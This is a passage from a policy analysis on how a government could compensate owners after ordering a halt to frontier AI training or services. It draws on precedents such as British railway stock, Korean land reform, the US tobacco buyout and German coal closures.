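Britain paid its railway shareholders this way. According to Hansard (1967), the record of the British Parliament, they received stock with a face value of £927 million, which paid 3 percent a year and would fall due between 1978 and 1988. The terms were already controversial in 1946, when a questioner in Parliament complained that stock paying 2.5 percent would give owners £25.5 million a year, while the railways and London's transport board were receiving £43 million under a wartime agreement (Hansard, 1946).

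The final rate was a little better, but owners still lost income. They received £308 million of interest from 1948 to 1958, compared with £389 million of interest and dividends from 1929 to 1939, according to Hansard (1960). Inflation made the loss much worse. By March 1968, £100 of the stock had a purchasing value of £30 11s, a minister said in Hansard (1968). Prices had roughly doubled in twenty years, so the stock must also have been trading well below its face value. An owner who kept it would have collected £60 of interest, worth about £43 in 1948 money. After two decades, the stock and interest together were therefore worth roughly £74 for every £100 of compensation.

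Shareholders called the terms virtual confiscation, but *‘A very poor bag of physical assets’* (1996), a history of the dispute, concludes that the government had overestimated what the railways were worth. Anyone could trade the stock, so a minister could not say how much of it the original owners still held (Hansard, 1975). Owners who sold early passed the later losses to the buyers.

South Korea tried to protect landlords from inflation when it took their farmland in 1950 and sold it to their tenants. *Land Reform in Korea* (2012) reports that the price was one and a half times a year's harvest, paid over five years, and that the government set the amount owed in rice instead of money. After the Korean War began, the government paid late, partly to hold down inflation, and converted the rice into cash at an official price far below the market price. The payments were worth about a quarter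 of the promised rice at market prices. Many landlords had already sold their compensation securities, typically for less than half their value.

The tenants had to pay the government in rice, so the state gained from the difference and spent some of the money on irrigation. Japanese landlords had no protection from inflation. According to Taiwan Review, a government magazine, it left their cash bonds worth so little that the reform looked almost like confiscation.

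AI owners would be wise to ask for inflation-linked bonds, which the US Treasury already sells. They should also prefer bonds to instalments that Congress must approve every year, because a later Congress could refuse an instalment much more easily than it could default on a bond.

### Making the industry pay

The American tobacco buyout cost taxpayers almost nothing. Cigarette makers and importers funded the payments to farmers and farm owners, according to USDA's *Tobacco Transition Payment Programs*. The government charged these companies every quarter from 2005 to 2014, up to a total of $10.14 billion, under the rules in eCFR's *Tobacco Transition Assessments*. The law, as published by CustomsMobile, required each year's charges to cover that year's payments. If the charges fell short, the government had to bill the companies for more, according to FindLaw.

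This worked because Congress abolished the quotas and left the cigarette business alone. A training halt is the closest equivalent in AI, since developers could go on selling their existing models. On the cost basis, a halt would cost $95 billion to $240 billion. Spread over ten years at 5 percent interest, that is $12 billion to $31 billion a year, or 10 to 26 percent of the current combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta could share the charge, which might make it bearable. But on the market basis, the yearly charge would be at least $168 billion, more than Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue.

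After a service withdrawal, the developers would have almost no revenue to tax. The rule that makes the remaining companies cover any shortfall would then do harm. If ten companies owe $1 billion each and five close, the other five would owe $2 billion each, which may force some of them to close too.

The government could charge the hyperscalers, which have other income. But they own most of the AI data centres and chips, so they would also receive most of the cost-basis compensation. Amazon, for example, would pay about as much as it received. A wider tax on cloud computing or online advertising would raise substantial revenue, but largely from customers who had nothing to do with the danger.

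A levy would work better if it began before any order. A 5 percent levy on the $1.5 trillion that the nine largest cloud companies may spend in 2027 would raise $75 billion a year. At that rate, a fund would take seven to twelve years to cover today's cost-basis bill for a service withdrawal, and the bill is growing faster than the fund would. The levy would still help a little by discouraging some construction.

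### Buying less

The government might buy only the newest chips, on the theory that the most dangerous models require them. Chips bought in 2026 account for about two-thirds of the value of the world's AI hardware, or $470 billion. Removing them would leave about 20 million H100 equivalents, as many as makers had sold by the end of 2025. The government would therefore pay about two-thirds of the price of buying all the hardware to set the world's AI computing power back by eleven months. Developers could also build larger clusters from old chips, and makers would sell new ones unless the law prohibited it.

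Older chips are cheaper to buy out. In Sarı's index, advertised rents for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour over two years, while rents for the newest more than doubled. But older chips do less computing, so a government should compare prices per unit of computing power.

A government could use an auction to buy chips more cheaply, asking owners how much they would accept per H100 equivalent and taking the lowest offers. Germany held tenders like this for closing hard-coal and small lignite plants, aiming to remove the most emissions for the least money while keeping plants the grid couldn't do without, as PubAffairs Bruxelles reports. Competition among chip owners would be weak, though, because a handful of companies own most of the chips and would know how badly the government needed to buy. The German regulator also planned seven tenders over about four years,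 which is far too slow for an emergency.

If the government bought only the frontier developers, it would pay $2.4 trillion to $2.9 trillion for Anthropic and OpenAI and take over their debts and contracts, including Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments. It could avoid the contracts by buying only the models. All five large developers' existing models would cost about $45 billion on the cost basis, but the developers' shareholders and suppliers would sue for more. Google's and Meta's AI divisions aren't separate companies with shares to buy, so even if the government bought Anthropic and OpenAI outright, it would have to ban Google's and Meta's frontier models or negotiate for them.

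The narrowest option is for the government to buy only the right to train new models. Tobacco farmers made a similar sale when they gave up their quotas but kept their land and could plant whatever they liked. A developer would keep its existing models and customers, and the government's bill would be the same as for a training halt.

Buying this right from one developer at a time would be a mistake, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals and so would demand nearly its full value. Tobacco quotas also came with a list of holders. AI training has no such list, so any company with enough chips could announce a plan to train a frontier model and ask the government to pay it not to. A legislature would have to ban training first and then pay only companies that were already training by some date before the ban.

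### Making payment depend on later events

Much of the market-basis bill is for profits that may never arrive. Germany faced a smaller version of this problem with the power company LEAG, whose lignite plants will close in stages between 2028 and 2038. Nobody could say whether the plants would still have been profitable by then, so Germany agreed to pay about €1.2 billion for the costs of closing, and up to €550 million more if the plants would otherwise have made money (Clean Energy Wire, *EU “in principle” approves €1.75 bln phase-out compensation for eastern German coal*). Officials will use a formula to calculate the lost profits when each plant closes (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*).

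That formula would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Electricity will still have a price in 2038, so an official can estimate what a closed plant would have earned. If frontier AI services were withdrawn worldwide, no market would remain from which to estimate Anthropic's lost profits.

A permitted restart is a clearer event to bet on. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion before the order, and would be worth $60 billion in present value if the government later let it reopen. Officials see a 30 percent chance of this, so they value the right to reopen, if the government allows it, at $18 billion. The owners think the danger is exaggerated and put the chance at 60 percent, so they value the right at $36 billion. They should therefore accept $64 billion in cash plus that right, which saves the government $36 billion in cash. Owners who are more confident that their models are safe should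 need less cash.

The government could instead pay the full $100 billion and require the owners to return part of it if they reopened. The owners would prefer this, but the government would struggle to collect the money years later from a company that had already given it to shareholders.

Both versions give owners a strong reason to lobby for a restart before it is safe. They also require somebody to keep the company running and its models secure while the staff find other jobs. Keeping assets ready to restart also costs money. In 2022, when natural gas was scarce, Germany placed five lignite plants in a reserve that could return to the market, according to VLAIO, a Flemish government agency. Agence Europe puts the aid for keeping them ready until March 2024 at €450 million. AI chips would be harder to hold in reserve because they lose value quickly.

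### Turning stranded data centres into a public cloud

The last way to lower the bill is to find a public use for what the government has bought. The best-developed proposal is *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026), released in March 2026 by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. It proposes that Congress prepare for a collapse in AI investment. Ramzanali expected that some smaller cloud companies, and companies set up to own particular data centres, might become insolvent. Courts could then auction their buildings and chips at very low prices.

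Congress would authorise the national laboratories and state computing centres to bid for the machines, which would become a public cloud, a government-run alternative to renting from Amazon or Microsoft. Researchers could use it through the National AI Research Resource, a programme whose pilot already gives them access to public and commercial computing. Ramzanali warns government bidders not to drive up the prices themselves. He opposes bailing out AI companies and says any relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares.

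The plan assumes that sellers are desperate, private buyers are scarce and the chips are still useful. Neither of the first two conditions held for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) compared finding chips to rent early that year with booking seats on the last flight out. A training halt might not produce a fire sale either.

A service withdrawal would lower the price of data centers. A one-gigawatt site that cost $38 billion to build might sell for $13 billion to $22 billion, and biology labs or weather forecasters could lawfully use it. But because the government would have caused the low price, it might owe the owner more than the purchase price, which is all it would owe after a market crash. If it owes cost-basis compensation, it must pay the owner of a new site the full $38 billion, either all at once for the site or partly as compensation and partly as a purchase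 price.

The public cloud therefore saves money only if public agencies get more value from the site than a private buyer would pay for it. They might for the first few gigawatts, since many researchers can't afford enough computing, but this seems much less likely for the half of the world's AI computing that a service withdrawal would free. The government would also have to pay the running costs and replace the chips every few years as they became obsolete.

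Some sites may attract no user at any price. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives discusses a similar plan for Canada but points to a $1.3 billion data centre in Quebec that the telecoms company Ericsson abandoned ten months after building it. Several years later it was still mostly vacant. The think tank also suggests using stranded machines to build a public AI model. After a service withdrawal, that would be lawful only if the model stayed well below the frontier, which inspectors would have to check.

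The plan fails almost completely in a compute shutdown, because a public cloud is itself a large data centre that the order would switch off. National laboratories could take some chips for small sites, but the bill already subtracts that modest salvage value.
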